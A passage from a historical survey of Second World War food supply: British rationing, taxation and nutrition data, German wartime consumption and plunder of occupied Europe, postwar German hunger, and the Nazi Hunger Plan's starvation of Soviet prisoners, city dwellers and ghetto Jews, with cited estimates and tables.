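A guaranteed ration is of little use to a family that cannot afford it. In early 1941 Keynes, by then at the Treasury, estimated that over the coming year incomes would rise by at least £150 million, while the supply of consumer goods and services would fall by at least £350 million. People would have about £500 million more than they could spend at existing prices, and if they tried to spend it, prices would rise or goods would run out.

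The government planned for taxes to absorb about half of this excess and voluntary savings the rest. It raised the standard rate of income tax to 50 percent and extended the tax to more than three million new taxpayers. Part of the extra tax was a compulsory loan, which the state promised to repay after the war, as Keynes had proposed in 1939.

The government also subsidised basic foods, beginning with bread, flour, milk, bacon and home-produced meat in January 1940. In April 1941 it promised to keep the official cost-of-living index between 25 and 30 percent above its level at the start of the war. By mid-1941 average weekly earnings were more than 40 percent higher than in October 1938, partly because people were working longer hours. Most families with a worker could therefore afford their rations.

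### How well people ate

Before the war the British food supply provided about 3,000 calories per person a day. In the first half of 1941, the worst period, it provided 2,680, according to the Combined Food Board's *Food Consumption Levels in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom* (1944). American supplies then helped raise it to a little over 2,800, where it stayed. These figures measure the food available, so people ate somewhat less. The Board calculated that supplies in 1943 still exceeded average needs, though by a smaller margin than in North America.

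The Ministry of Food asked samples of urban working-class families to record their purchases for a week. The table shows how their diet changed during the worst shortages.

| Grams per person per week | October 1940 | April–June 1941 | October–December 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh meat | 540 | 345 | 400 |
| Cheese | 75 | 30 | 80 |
| Butter and margarine | 160 | 185 | 185 |
| Sugar | 225 | 225 | 285 |
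| Potatoes | 1,770 | 2,055 | 2,120 |
| Bread and flour, as flour | 1,555 | 1,720 | 1,655 |

The survey left out meals away from home, which provided perhaps a tenth of people's calories. Its sample of towns also changed during 1941, but not enough to explain the large falls in meat and cheese. By 1943, cereals and potatoes supplied 43 percent of the nation's calories, up from 34 percent before the war.

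In the spring of 1941 the Ministry of Food thought it saw signs of malnutrition. Hancock and Gowing found too little evidence to settle the matter, but they pointed out that people could still buy as much white bread as they wanted. The government's Oxford Nutrition Surveys later examined people's diets and health and largely found that both had held up well, according to The MERL's *Object 23 Ration Book* (2021).

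The diet contained more vitamins and minerals than before the war, and much of the improvement came from food policy. From July 1940 the National Milk Scheme gave young children and expectant mothers milk free or at a reduced price. In late 1941 children under five in the ministry's survey received an average of 6.5 pints a week through the scheme. For the first time in the survey, families with children were buying more milk per person than families without. From December 1941 the state also gave small children cod liver oil and blackcurrant syrup, and it later replaced the syrup with American orange juice. Darker flour and more vegetables improved the diet of the rest of the population.

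Poor families probably gained most, largely because they found work. *How hungry were the poor in late 1930s Britain?* (Gazeley, Newell and colleagues, 2022) analysed household records from 1937 to 1939 and found that the diets of families with an unemployed head provided about 20 percent less energy than those of working families. Families headed by women had about 10 percent less than those headed by men. School meals and milk made children's diets much healthier, especially in unemployed families, but did not remove every deficiency. By mid-1941 war production had almost ended unemployment, and wages had risen most in some of the worst-paid jobs. Rationing and subsidies then kept richer people from bidding up the price of the food these families could now afford.

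Nobody can measure the two effects separately, because the wartime survey did not regularly record incomes. The ministry asked about incomes in 1943 but gave up because so few families answered. No survey followed the same poor households from the late 1930s into the war.

Infant mortality is weaker evidence for food policy than it first appears.

| | 1936 | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
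|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 62 | 55 | 53 | 60 | 63 | 53 | 52 | 48 | 49 |

The infant mortality rate fell by almost a quarter between 1941 and 1944, as the milk and vitamin schemes were expanding. But 1941 was an exceptionally bad year, with heavy bombing, mass evacuation and poor food supplies. Measured from 1939, the rate fell by only four deaths per 1,000 births in six years, after falling by nine in the previous three. Better wages and new drugs against infection probably helped too. Still, infants were no less likely to survive after six years of war and lower consumption.

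### Resentment and evasion

A healthy diet could still be dull and tiring to provide. Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska's *Austerity in Britain*, as summarised in John Singleton's review (2000), describes widespread grumbling and a thriving black market. Officials suspected that 90 percent of people who claimed to have lost their ration books were lying, but usually issued new ones because they could not prove it. Criminals forged coupons, which were easier to copy than banknotes. Farmers held back food, and many people who condemned the black market occasionally bought from it. In her view, this evasion weakened the equality that rationing was meant to create but did not destroy it. Guaranteed rations probably helped, since families could buy their basic foods legally at controlled prices.

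Women bore most of the burden. They did the queuing and cooking, had fewer chances to eat in works canteens, and often gave part of their own rations to their husbands and children. The ministry's survey recorded what each household bought but not who ate it, so some housewives may have eaten considerably less than its averages.

Resentment grew after the fighting ended. The government kept most controls and in 1946 rationed bread, which it had never done during the war. Ministers blamed the world food shortage, the lack of foreign currency and the need to feed Germany, but most people could not understand why the government had not at least relaxed rationing. Zweiniger-Bargielowska concludes that the Conservatives exploited housewives' anger and that this contributed significantly to Labour's defeat in the 1951 election.

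## Germany, 1939–1948: consumption at home and supplies from occupied Europe

Between 1939 and 1943 household consumption in Germany fell by about a fifth. Townspeople had enough to eat for most of the war, but only because Germany took food, goods and workers from the countries it had conquered. Once it lost those countries, rations fell steeply, and the worst hunger came after the war.

### The dispute over civilian sacrifice

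The economist Nicholas Kaldor, who studied the German war economy for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey at the end of the war, concluded that Germany had not fought a total war or forced harsh sacrifices on its own people. In his view, Hitler trusted in speed more than in superior strength and planned a series of short campaigns, which required many well-equipped divisions but not an economy fully converted to war. Burton Klein, who also worked on the survey, reached a similar conclusion in 1959. The historian Alan Milward called this a "Blitzkrieg economy" and thought the war had burdened Germans very little until early 1942. By then the German advance in Russia had stalled and the United States had entered the war.

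Richard Overy challenged this view in 1988. He argued that the Nazi government had deliberately held down living standards before the war to pay for rearmament, and that Hitler personally demanded further cuts once the fighting began. The government wanted to guarantee everyone a bare minimum, share goods evenly and avoid another turnip winter. Buchheim (2010), in *Der Mythos vom „Wohlleben“* ("The Myth of the Good Life"), sides with Overy and considers the idea of a Blitzkrieg economy largely refuted, most recently by Adam Tooze.

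The table shows two estimates of German consumption, one by Klein and one by the British Bombing Survey Unit, which also made an estimate for Britain. All three come from Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*.

| 1939 = 100 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, household spending (Klein) | 93 | 87 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Germany, consumer goods (British survey) | 93 | 90 | 81 | 81 | 73 |
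| Britain, consumer goods (British survey) | 87 | 81 | 79 | 76 | 77 |

Klein's own figures support Overy on one important point. Consumption fell by about as much in 1940 and 1941 as in 1942, so there is no sign that the government spared civilians at first and then changed course. The British survey's figures fit Milward's account somewhat better, because they show only a small fall in 1941 and a large one in 1942. They also show that Britain cut its supply of consumer goods faster than Germany did, but Germans started from a standard of living that rearmament had already held down.

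These figures are totals, and the loss per head was smaller. Between 1939 and 1943 the armed forces grew from 4 to 23 percent of the working population, so about a tenth of all Germans left civilian life. Assuming civilians did all the household spending, their consumption per head fell by about 11 percent by 1943. The true loss was probably greater, since soldiers did some of the spending and millions of foreign workers used some of the goods.

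The military share of national income gives stronger support to Overy. By Harrison's figures, Germany used 44 percent for war in 1940 and 56 percent in 1941, about the same as Britain. The economy looked less mobilized because weapons output did not grow between those years, and much of the money went to a very large army. In 1941 Germany spent less on munitions than on soldiers' pay, while Britain spent more than three times as much on munitions as on pay.

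The evidence contradicts the claim that Germany held back from a full war effort until 1942, but it does not show that German civilians had suffered severely by then. Harrison and Voth warn that Klein's figures may overstate household consumption and certainly understate investment. For 1941 to 1943, later research found as much investment in industry alone as Klein had found in the whole economy.

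German households, like British ones, had money they could not spend. Workers' weekly wages rose by 14 percent between 1938 and 1944, and the official cost of living by 13 percent. Because shops had little to sell, Germans deposited over 40 billion marks more in savings banks than they withdrew between 1939 and 1943. Buchheim calls this forced saving and points out that it was the counterpart of the government's enormous borrowing. The government spent the borrowed money on the war, so nothing of value backed the savings when the war ended.

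### What a normal consumer could buy

Food rationing began on 28 August 1939, four days before Germany invaded Poland. The authorities soon divided townspeople into groups by age and type of work. "Normal consumers" were adults who received no supplement for heavy work, long hours or night shifts. They made up about 55 percent of the people who depended entirely on rations. Farm households kept food they produced and generally ate better.

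The table shows a normal consumer's weekly rations of the three main foods. Buchheim reconstructed them from an unpublished manuscript by Kurt Häfner, who had worked at a food research office in Berlin during the war. The last column is a rough calorie estimate, assuming 240 calories per 100 grams of bread, 200 for meat and 750 for fat.

| From | Bread (grams a week) | Meat | Fat | Calories a day from these foods |
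|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | 2,400 | 500 | 270 | 1,260 |
| July 1940 | 2,250 | 500 | 269 | 1,200 |
| June 1941 | 2,250 | 400 | 269 | 1,170 |
| April 1942 | 2,000 | 300 | 206 | 990 |
| October 1942 | 2,250 | 350 | 206 | 1,090 |
| May 1943 | 2,325 | 250 | 219 | 1,100 |
| September 1943 | 2,425 | 250 | 219 | 1,140 |
| October 1944 | 2,225 | 250 | 219 | 1,070 |
| February 1945 | 1,978 | 222 | 194 | 950 |
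| March 1945 | 1,755 | 222 | 167 | 840 |
| April 1945 | 1,700 | 250 | 125 | 790 |

People also received sugar, jam, cheese and cereal products, and could buy potatoes without a national ration card until April 1942. Whole milk went only to children, pregnant women and nursing mothers. Real coffee had practically disappeared from the shops.

The shortages behind the ration cut of April 1942 had developed over two years. The bread grain harvest of 1940 was 22 percent smaller than that of 1939, and the government maintained the bread ration by drawing on its reserves, which fell from 4.6 million tons to less than 1 million between July 1940 and July 1941. The next harvest was better, but by the spring of 1942 stocks were so low that officials were not sure they could feed the population until the summer. Meat was short because farmers lacked animal feed. Commercial slaughterhouses were killing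 fewer than half as many pigs as before the war, which also reduced the supply of fat.

Many workers complained that they were always hungry, and some said, wrongly, that people had eaten better in the First World War. In 1916 a normal consumer had received only 1,400 grams of bread, 250 of meat and 100 of fat a week. The workers' anger worried the government. In October 1942, after the new harvest, it restored the bread ration in full and the meat ration in part, and added 200 grams of meat for Christmas, but it never restored the fat ration.

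In June 1942 officials in Berlin compared German rations with British ones. The British could still buy as much bread, potatoes and coffee as they wanted, and their meat ration was between one third and two thirds larger. Buchheim judges that British supplies in mid-1942 were nearly as good as Germany's had been in the autumn of 1939.

In May 1943 the government cut the meat ration to half its 1939 level. Herbert Backe, who by then ran the food ministry, explained that Germany could no longer get extra meat by reducing its herds, because it would lose butter as well. Many people connected the cut with the army's defeats. In July Martin Bormann, the Nazi Party's head of administration, forbade the police to check people buying fruit and vegetables privately in the countryside. Buchheim suspects he wanted to avoid making the public any angrier.

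Food supplies worsened throughout 1944, although the main rations hardly changed until October. The authorities hid the shortage by replacing part of the fat ration with meat on the bone or minced fatty pork. Some of the meat came from cattle that Germans had driven back from the approaching fronts. In Essen, the potato ration fell to less than 60 percent of its early 1943 level. The food ministry even laid claim to the potatoes left in the cellars of bombed houses.

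Harrison and Voth give the calories in rations for an average member of a worker's family, so the war years can be compared with the first year of peace.

| | 1939/40 | 1940/41 | 1941/42 | 1942/43 | 1943/44 | 1944/45 | 1945/46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories a day | 2,435 | 2,445 | 1,928 | 2,078 | 1,981 | 1,671 | 1,412 |

The fall of more than 500 calories in 1941/42 is hard to reconcile with the rations. The April cut came more than halfway through that year and took less than 200 calories a day from a normal consumer's bread, meat and fat. Potatoes or a change of method may explain the rest. Harrison and Voth also calculated the energy in six groups of rationed food, without potatoes, for a family whose main earner did normal work. The energy content was only 4 to 7 percent lower at the end of 1944 than at the end of 1939, while protein was about 12 percent lower. Rations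 probably declined less before 1945 than the yearly figures suggest, although food quality also declined.

The German diet was poor enough to affect people's health. An SS report of 1943 described severe tiredness, irritability and considerable weight loss among people who did intellectual work. New cases of tuberculosis almost doubled between 1938 and 1943, while in Britain they rose by about a fifth from 1939. Until 1943, however, the death rate among German civilians was no higher than in England and Wales. In Bavaria in 1944, the death rate rose from 122 to 191 per 10,000 people in towns and from 127 to 145 in the countryside. Food shortages contributed to the increases, but bombing may account for much of the difference between town and countryside.

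### What occupied Europe supplied

In 1943 Germany used 76 percent of its national income for war. It financed 60 percentage points of this itself, and net imports, mostly from occupied countries, covered the other 16, about a fifth of the war effort. Without these imports, the same war effort would have left 24 percent of national income for civilian uses instead of 40, a cut of two fifths.

According to Klein's figures, Germany's yearly government spending rose by 64 billion marks at 1939 prices between 1939 and 1943 as its war effort grew. Higher output supplied 21 billion of this increase. Net imports supplied 20 billion, more than the 14 billion that came from lower household consumption. Lower investment supplied the remaining 9 billion.

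Germany obtained many of these goods through occupation payments. It charged defeated countries for occupying them and collected the money in their own currencies. In France, for example, German soldiers and officials used the francs to buy food and machinery. France lost the goods and received little in return, because its own government had supplied the francs. In 1943 Western Europe supplied 70 percent of the revenue from occupation payments, and France alone more than 40 percent.

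Germany also set exchange rates that overvalued the mark. Suppose one mark in Germany and 10 francs in France bought the same amount of food. At a rate of 20 francs to the mark, a German soldier could buy twice as much in France as at home, and French sellers received half as much in marks for anything they exported to Germany.

Harrison and Voth cite an estimate that occupied and dependent countries contributed 93.6 billion marks during the war, almost a year's prewar German output. Only about a tenth came from the occupied East, although Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly to seize its food, and German occupation policy starved vast numbers of Soviet civilians and prisoners of war. Klein's import figures are too low because they leave out what German troops bought and consumed abroad, as well as goods the troops took without paying.

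The East supplied more in labour. By 1944 one in five civilian workers in German industry, transport and agriculture was a foreigner, and many had been brought by force. The 16 percentage points do not include what these workers produced in Germany.

Foreign labour helped sustain German farm output during the Second World War. In the First World War, German farms lost most of their male workers, and by 1917 their output had fallen by about 40 percent. In the Second World War, up to 2.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war replaced the absent German workers, and output in 1943 was only 10 percent below its 1939 level.

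Between 1939/40 and 1943/44, net foreign deliveries supplied about 12 percent of the grain and a fifth of the meat that German soldiers and civilians used. Grain provided far more calories than meat, so about an eighth of Germany's food energy probably came from abroad. This estimate assumes that other foods followed a similar pattern, although Germany probably imported a smaller share of its potatoes. It also leaves out the food that foreigners grew on German farms.

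Much of the foreign food never entered Germany, because the army ate it in the occupied countries. Civilians still benefited, because every soldier who ate French or Ukrainian meat left more German meat for people at home. In the spring of 1941 a soldier in the field received 1,560 grams of meat a week, three times as much as a normal consumer.

Some historians have concluded from these transfers that Germans lived well. Hans-Ulrich Wehler described their food supply as excellent until the autumn of 1944. Götz Aly went further in 2005, arguing that plunder made most Germans better off than ever before and kept them loyal to Hitler. By Aly's account, as Tooze summarises it in *Chartbook 186 Solicitous dictatorship*, businesses and people with high incomes paid 20 percent of the cost of the war, and plunder from Jews and occupied Europe covered 70 percent.

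Aly's figure of 70 percent is much too high. Buchheim points out that Aly ignored the government's borrowing, which took resources from German consumers as soon as the government spent the money. By Klein's figures, net imports were worth about 19 percent of government spending between 1940 and 1943. Even the larger estimate of 93.6 billion marks for the whole war is less than 30 percent of spending in those four years. A review in sehepunkte (2005) concludes more convincingly that plunder kept ordinary Germans from going hungry but could not make up for the shortages that rearmament, isolation from world trade and cuts in consumer industries had caused.

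### Why the worst hunger came after the war

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each governed a zone. Over the following year, the average ration for a worker's family was 1,412 calories a day, 29 percent less than in 1943/44. The French zone had the lowest rations. The shortages were worst in the harsh winter of 1947, according to *For the Hungry Have No Past* (Weinreb 2012).

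The end of the war did not soon give civilians more food, because the war effort had been bringing food into Germany. Deliveries from the occupied countries had stopped, and the soldiers who had been fed there were now prisoners or back home. The foreigners who had worked on German farms were free to leave. Poland and the Soviet Union took over the eastern provinces, which had supplied much of Germany's grain. Millions of Germans fled from the east or were expelled, and the population of the four occupation zones rose from 59.8 million in 1939 to 65.9 million in 1946. Farmers were short of fertilizer, and bombing had wrecked the railways that carried food to the cities.

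The Allies had not planned to feed Germany. During the war their experts considered it one of the best-fed countries in Europe and expected its food system to survive defeat. Food was scarce around the world, and the countries Germany had occupied had a strong claim to relief. In the last days of the war, Nazis destroyed food stores, and Soviet troops then confiscated some of what was left.

Germans came out of the war with savings they had been unable to spend, but there was hardly anything to buy at official prices. Farmers therefore had little reason to sell their produce legally. People queued for rations, gathered berries and nuts, and bartered on the black market. In June 1948 a currency reform in the western zones wiped out most of their wartime savings. Weinreb dates the "Hunger Years" from 1945 to 1949, and Schlemmer notes that more and more West Germans could eat their fill by the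 early 1950s.

Nobody established how many Germans died of hunger in these years. German doctors described mass starvation, but Allied doctors could not confirm it. The largest Allied study, by British researchers in Wuppertal, found no deaths from hunger alone in the British zone. An average ration of 1,412 calories is less than a wholly inactive woman needs, so most people must have been getting more food than their rations. German doctors looked for proof of mass starvation in hunger-related swelling, body weights and death rates, and gave up each measure when the results were not what they expected.

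These findings make widespread starvation unlikely, but they do not show that Germans were well fed. Tuberculosis, influenza and childbirth are more dangerous to people who eat too little, and the occupation authorities refused to count such deaths as evidence of mass hunger. Some German records showed fewer deaths from heart disease and diabetes, but this is weak evidence of good nutrition because both diseases can become less deadly when people eat less.

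The western Allies increased their food aid even though the medical evidence remained weak, mainly because, Weinreb argues, they feared that hungry Germans would turn to communism or back to Nazism. General Lucius Clay, the military governor of the American zone, warned that Germans would not choose democracy on 1,000 calories a day over communism on 1,500. Germany soon received most of the food parcels that American civilians sent to Europe.

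The hunger after 1945 changed how Germans remembered the war. Schlemmer quotes a common recollection: "We didn't go hungry in the war, after the war we went hungry." The comparison is accurate, but many people also came to remember the Nazi years as a time of good food, although food had been one of the most common causes of complaint during the war. Memories from after 1945 are therefore poor evidence of how well Germans had eaten, and ration records are much more reliable.

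Weinreb argues that hunger also helped Germans to see themselves as victims. In a 1947 survey by the American authorities, most of the explanations Germans gave for the food shortage blamed the Allies. Many accused Soviet troops of taking their food, or resented the rations of Jewish survivors in displaced persons camps. Some newspapers and politicians compared German rations with those in Nazi concentration camps. German communists were almost alone in blaming Hitler's war for the shortage. When people said they had eaten better under Hitler, the communists reminded them that the occupied countries had gone hungry at the time.

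## The Hunger Plan and starvation in German-occupied Eastern Europe

Hunger in occupied Europe was worst in the Soviet territory that Germany invaded in June 1941. Before the invasion, German officials planned to seize its grain and accepted that tens of millions of people would starve. Historians call this the Hunger Plan. Germany never had the means to carry it out in full, but about 3 million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, and more than a million civilians starved, most of them in large cities.

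### The grain calculation

The plan came mainly from Herbert Backe, then state secretary in the food ministry, a senior official below the minister. Backe came from the Russian Empire and had written a dissertation on Russian grain farming. By early 1941 Germany's grain reserves were shrinking fast, and most of the countries it had occupied also needed to import food. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) describes how Backe promised Hitler large gains in food from Soviet territory, above all from Ukraine. In February Hitler gave him a special commission, which Backe had to keep secret even from his own minister.

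On 2 May 1941 General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, met Backe and other state secretaries. According to the one-page record, Germany could continue the war only if all German armed forces were fed from Russia in the war's third year. *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), the translation in the Nuremberg Trials Project, adds that "many millions of people will be starved to death" if Germany takes what it needs. The German original has *zig Millionen*, or tens of millions.

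Three weeks later the agricultural section of the Economic Staff East issued detailed guidelines. Thomas had set up the Staff to follow directly behind the troops and save stocks from destruction (Gibbons 1977). The Allies found the guidelines among the captured files of the German High Command, according to the trial transcript on the history website PHDN (1945), and the International Military Tribunal (1949) later printed them in German.

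The planners began by asking why Soviet grain exports were so much lower than those of the Russian Empire. Between 1909 and 1913 the empire had exported about 11 million tons of grain a year, a third of the grain on the world market. The Soviet Union now exported 2 million tons at most, although its farmers were sowing more land and, according to official figures, harvesting more. The planners dismissed the harvest figures because Soviet statisticians estimated the crop standing in the fields and ignored what farmers lost while harvesting it. They assumed that harvests were no larger than before 1914 and that exports had fallen because the country was consuming more of its grain. Its population had grown from 140 to 170.5 million, the share living in towns had risen from about 10 to 30 percent, and the number of pigs had doubled.

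They then estimated what each person and each horse consumed in a year, counting potatoes at their value in grain.

| | Per person (kg) | Per horse (kg) | Left for export (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Empire, 1909–13 | 170 | 350 | about 10 |
| Soviet Union before the invasion | 250 | 800 | 1 |
| German target | 220 | 600 | 8.7 |

Taking 30 kilograms a year from each of 170.5 million people would free about 5.1 million tons, and the cut for 17.5 million horses would free another 3.5 million. The total is close to the planners' figure of 8.7 million. The planners concluded that the Russian surplus depended mainly on how much Russians ate and much less on the size of the harvest.

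If the cut had been shared equally, each person would have lost 12 percent of their grain, which alone would probably not have caused mass starvation. But the planners did not think they could make millions of people eat a little less. In Poland, France and Belgium, farms with food to spare lay close to the towns that needed it, so people traded on the black market. In the Soviet Union, most of the surplus came from the black-earth belt in the south and from the Caucasus, while the forest zone in the north, including Moscow and Leningrad, depended on deliveries. If Germany stopped those deliveries, the north would bear the whole loss. The planners thought that the northern industrial regions and the Urals drew 5 to 10 million tons of grain a year from the south, enough for 20 to 40 million people at 250 kilograms per person.

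The planners wrote of the north that "many tens of millions of people in this area will become superfluous" and would die or have to move to Siberia. They admitted that no trains would be available for the move. They opposed saving these people with southern grain because it would weaken Germany's ability to withstand the blockade. They even ruled out rationing in the north, since rations would give the population a claim on the German administration.

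The army had first priority for the food. Two thirds of the army was to be fed entirely from the east, which the planners calculated would require 1 million tons of bread grain a year, 1.2 million tons of fodder grain, and meat equivalent to another 2.4 million tons of grain. German civilians came next, and for them vegetable oil took priority over grain. Hitler also wanted to reverse the latest cut in the German meat ration by the autumn. The planners therefore proposed to seize the north's pigs and cattle quickly, before their owners ran out of feed and slaughtered the animals for themselves.

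As in Russia in 1916, farmers would deliver enough grain only if they could buy manufactured goods in return. Most of the factories were in the north, where the German planners meant to let industry collapse, so they proposed to seize the goods already there and barter them for food. They also insisted on keeping the Soviet collective farms, because German managers could not supervise millions of separate peasant holdings.

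### What happened in the cities

Germany could not cut off the whole north because it never conquered most of it. The army failed to take Moscow or Leningrad and never reached the Urals. In the areas it did occupy, it had too few soldiers to watch every road, and townspeople went to the villages to exchange their belongings for food. In an interview with Rees, the historian Adam Tooze argues that Germany could not realistically have starved 30 to 40 million people with the forces it had behind the front. In his view, the planners arrived at such numbers because they needed the German war economy to look viable in 1941 and 1942.

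The invasion still caused severe hunger. Too few railways ran east to supply the army, so the troops took much of their food from the surrounding country. Tooze says that ordinary soldiers condemned hundreds of thousands of people to death simply by feeding themselves. In August 1941, during the battle of Smolensk, the army put many of its men to work on the harvest. Retreating Soviet forces had also destroyed food stores or removed their contents.

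Leningrad came closest to what the planners had imagined. On 8 September 1941 German troops reached the shore of Lake Ladoga and cut the last land route into the city, while the Finnish army held the front to the north. Hitler decided against storming Leningrad, and later that month the German command decided to refuse any surrender because it did not want to feed the inhabitants. Supplies could arrive only across the lake, by boat in summer and over the ice in winter, and most civilians' official rations were far too small to live on. Soviet troops opened a narrow land corridor in January 1943 and ended the siege a year later. Estimates of civilian deaths range from more than 600,000 to about a million, most of them in the first winter.

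In occupied cities, German commanders and officials decided how much food the inhabitants could have. *Dying Hungry* (Feferman, 2021) quotes an order in which Erich von Manstein, the general commanding in Crimea, told his troops that much of the population of enemy towns would have to starve. On 2 December 1941, P. H. Seraphim, an expert working for the armed forces in Ukraine, reported to Thomas that Germany could get agricultural surpluses there only by reducing local trade to a minimum. His first proposed method was "eradicating surplus mouths", by which he meant Jews and residents of large Ukrainian cities, which, like Kyiv, would receive no food quota.

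Many people in Kyiv survived by bartering in the countryside. Kharkiv was closer to the front, and about 80,000 people died of hunger there during the occupation, according to an often-quoted estimate. This figure is much less certain than those for Leningrad, where a working Soviet administration registered deaths.

The occupiers soon introduced the rationing that the planners had ruled out. *Directives for the administration of the occupied territories* (Rosenberg and Musset, 1941) set maximum rations for towns in all the occupied Soviet territories except the Baltic states. This decree, dated 4 November, replaced one from early September, so the authorities were regulating civilian food within eleven weeks of the invasion. The table shows the weekly limits, with Feferman's calorie figures.

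| | Bread (grams a week) | Potatoes | Fat | Meat | Calories a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Useful work", southern sector | 2,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 | about 1,200 |
| No significant work | 1,500 | 2,000 | 70 | none | about 850 |
| Children under 14, and Jews | 750 | 1,000 | 35 | none | 420 |

Even the ration for people doing useful work was less than a completely inactive woman needs to survive in the short term, and at most a fifth of a town's population could receive it. People in heavy jobs that served Germany could get a supplement. These amounts were upper limits. The army, German agencies and deliveries to Germany came first, and officials had to keep rations as low as possible at first, with no meat or fat, so that people would use up their hoarded food. No town could have lived on these rations alone, so people relied on gardens, barter and relatives in the villages to survive.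 The authorities could hinder their access to this food but not stop it.

### Soviet prisoners of war

Prisoners of war had none of these other sources of food. Germany captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, and more than half of them died. Dieckmann and Quinkert (2015), in *Kriegführung und Hunger 1939-1945* ("Warfare and Hunger"), put the total at about 3 million, although their figures for the periods before and after the spring of 1942 add up to 3.3 million. About 2 million had died by that spring, roughly 8,000 a day since the invasion. Most died of hunger, or of cold and disease that hunger made more deadly. German units also shot many prisoners, especially Jews and Communist Party officials.

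The number of Soviet prisoners does not explain why so many died. German staffs had expected to capture up to 2 million men in the first eight weeks of the invasion. Germany had taken a similar number in the west in 1940, and very few of those men died in captivity. The army also deliberately chose whom to feed. In October 1941 it cut the rations of Soviet prisoners who were not working, and in November its quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, told staff officers that non-working prisoners in the camps were to starve.

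Historians disagree about whether, before the invasion, anyone had intended the prisoners to starve. Christian Streit argued that the men responsible had deliberately failed to arrange food for them. Arnold and Lübbers consider this disproved, citing research on the army's registration of prisoners. The ruralhistory.eu summary of Gesine Gerhard's *Nazi Hunger Politics* (2015) presents the starvation as the calculated strategy of a small group around Backe. Wagner's statement is good evidence of intent by November 1941, but it cannot show what the army had planned in the spring.

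### Food in the ghettos

The Germans had confined most Jews in occupied Poland to ghettos before invading the Soviet Union. In mid-1941 the official ration in Poland was about 2,613 calories a day for Germans, 699 for Poles and 184 for Jews. Nobody could live on 184 calories, and few Poles could live on 699, so both groups depended on illegal food. Poles could usually reach a market or a village, but Jews had to bring food into the ghettos past guards who shot smugglers.

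Feferman gives much higher figures for the ghettos: 1,665 calories for officials of the Jewish councils, 1,220 for people in legal work, 807 for refugees from other towns and still less for the unemployed. Feferman describes these as entitlements, but they are so far above the official ration that they probably show what people ate, including smuggled food. If so, smuggling provided most of the food in the ghettos, but most people were still starving.

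Children did much of the food smuggling because they could fit through small gaps in the ghetto walls, and many ended up feeding their parents. Peasants charged more because they risked punishment for selling to Jews, so families soon ran out of things to trade. A few people with money or official positions ate well until the deportations to the death camps began in 1942. In May 1941 a German Foreign Ministry representative reported from Warsaw that deaths from starvation had risen massively and that emaciated people were lying on the pavements. The historian Raul Hilberg estimated that 500,000 to 600,000 Jews died in the ghettos and labour camps of occupied Poland, partly from hunger.

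In much of the occupied Soviet Union, German units shot the Jews before they could die of hunger. Ghettos lasted longer in a few cities, such as Minsk, Vilnius and Kaunas, and their inhabitants suffered much as those in Polish ghettos did.

### The turn to Soviet labour

By the end of October 1941, the quick victory Germany had expected was in doubt, and its factories and mines were short of workers. Hitler then approved the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners in Germany. The decision came too late for most of those already captured. In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a senior labour official, complained that only 1.1 million of 3.9 million Soviet prisoners were left. The army had released certain groups, but most of the others were dead.

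Backe also came to see Soviet workers as worth feeding. An April 1942 entry in his wife's diary, cited in *Food and Genocide* (Gerhard 2009), records his view that Russian workers needed normal rations in order to work. This put him at odds with his own ministry, which was cutting German rations that same month.

The change saved lives, but prisoners continued to starve. By Dieckmann and Quinkert's figures, another 1.3 million prisoners died over the following three years, about 1,200 a day. This was far below the rate of the first winter, partly because fewer prisoners were still alive. Prisoners and forced labourers who could still work were more likely to be fed, while those who became too weak to work were in greater danger.

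The German authorities gave up the idea of starving the civilians of whole regions and settled for what Dieckmann and Quinkert call a selective hunger policy. Feeding one group usually meant giving little or nothing to another. As the war turned against Germany, the occupiers improved the food supply in some towns, partly by moving inhabitants to the countryside. Yet a chapter on eastern Belarus in 1943 and 1944, in Dieckmann and Quinkert's volume, takes its title from a German warning not to burden the army with "unneeded mouths".

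The improvement did almost nothing for Jews. The Germans had already killed the Jews in most of the occupied Soviet territories, and in the summer of 1942 they murdered the majority of Poland's Jews. The Nobel Peace Center's *Hitler's Hunger Plan* quotes a diary entry from that August in which Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland, remarked that sentencing 1.2 million Jews to die of hunger deserved only a passing note. Most of those 1.2 million people died in gas chambers rather than of hunger.

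### How many people starved

Estimates of the death toll differ mainly because they count different groups.

| Source | Who is counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dieckmann and Quinkert | Soviet prisoners of war, all causes | 3 to 3.3 million |
| Dieckmann and Quinkert | Victims of German hunger policy, mainly in large Soviet cities | over 1 million |
| Timothy Snyder | Soviet citizens starved by the German occupiers, 1941–44 | 4.2 million |
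| Nobel Peace Center | Soviet civilians, as a consequence of the plan | about 7 million |

Snyder, a historian of Eastern Europe, published the figure of 4.2 million deaths in *Bloodlands* (2010). It almost certainly includes prisoners of war, because Dieckmann and Quinkert's figures for prisoners and city dwellers add up to nearly the same total. If so, the two sources largely agree, and adding the prisoners to Snyder's total would count them twice. Not all 4.2 million deaths can be attributed to the plan of May 1941. About a million of the dead were probably people in Leningrad, which the planners had meant to starve. The prisoners' deaths were consistent with the same thinking but resulted more directly from army orders that autumn.

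The Nobel Peace Center gives no source for its figure of 7 million starved civilians. This is several times the other estimates, and it could be right only if it included very many deaths outside the big cities or from other causes.

Dieckmann and Quinkert's figure for civilians may be too low, because hunger in villages and small towns left fewer records, and people weakened by hunger often died of typhus or other diseases. All the estimates are far below the tens of millions of deaths that German officials expected.

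### Scarcity and racial ideology

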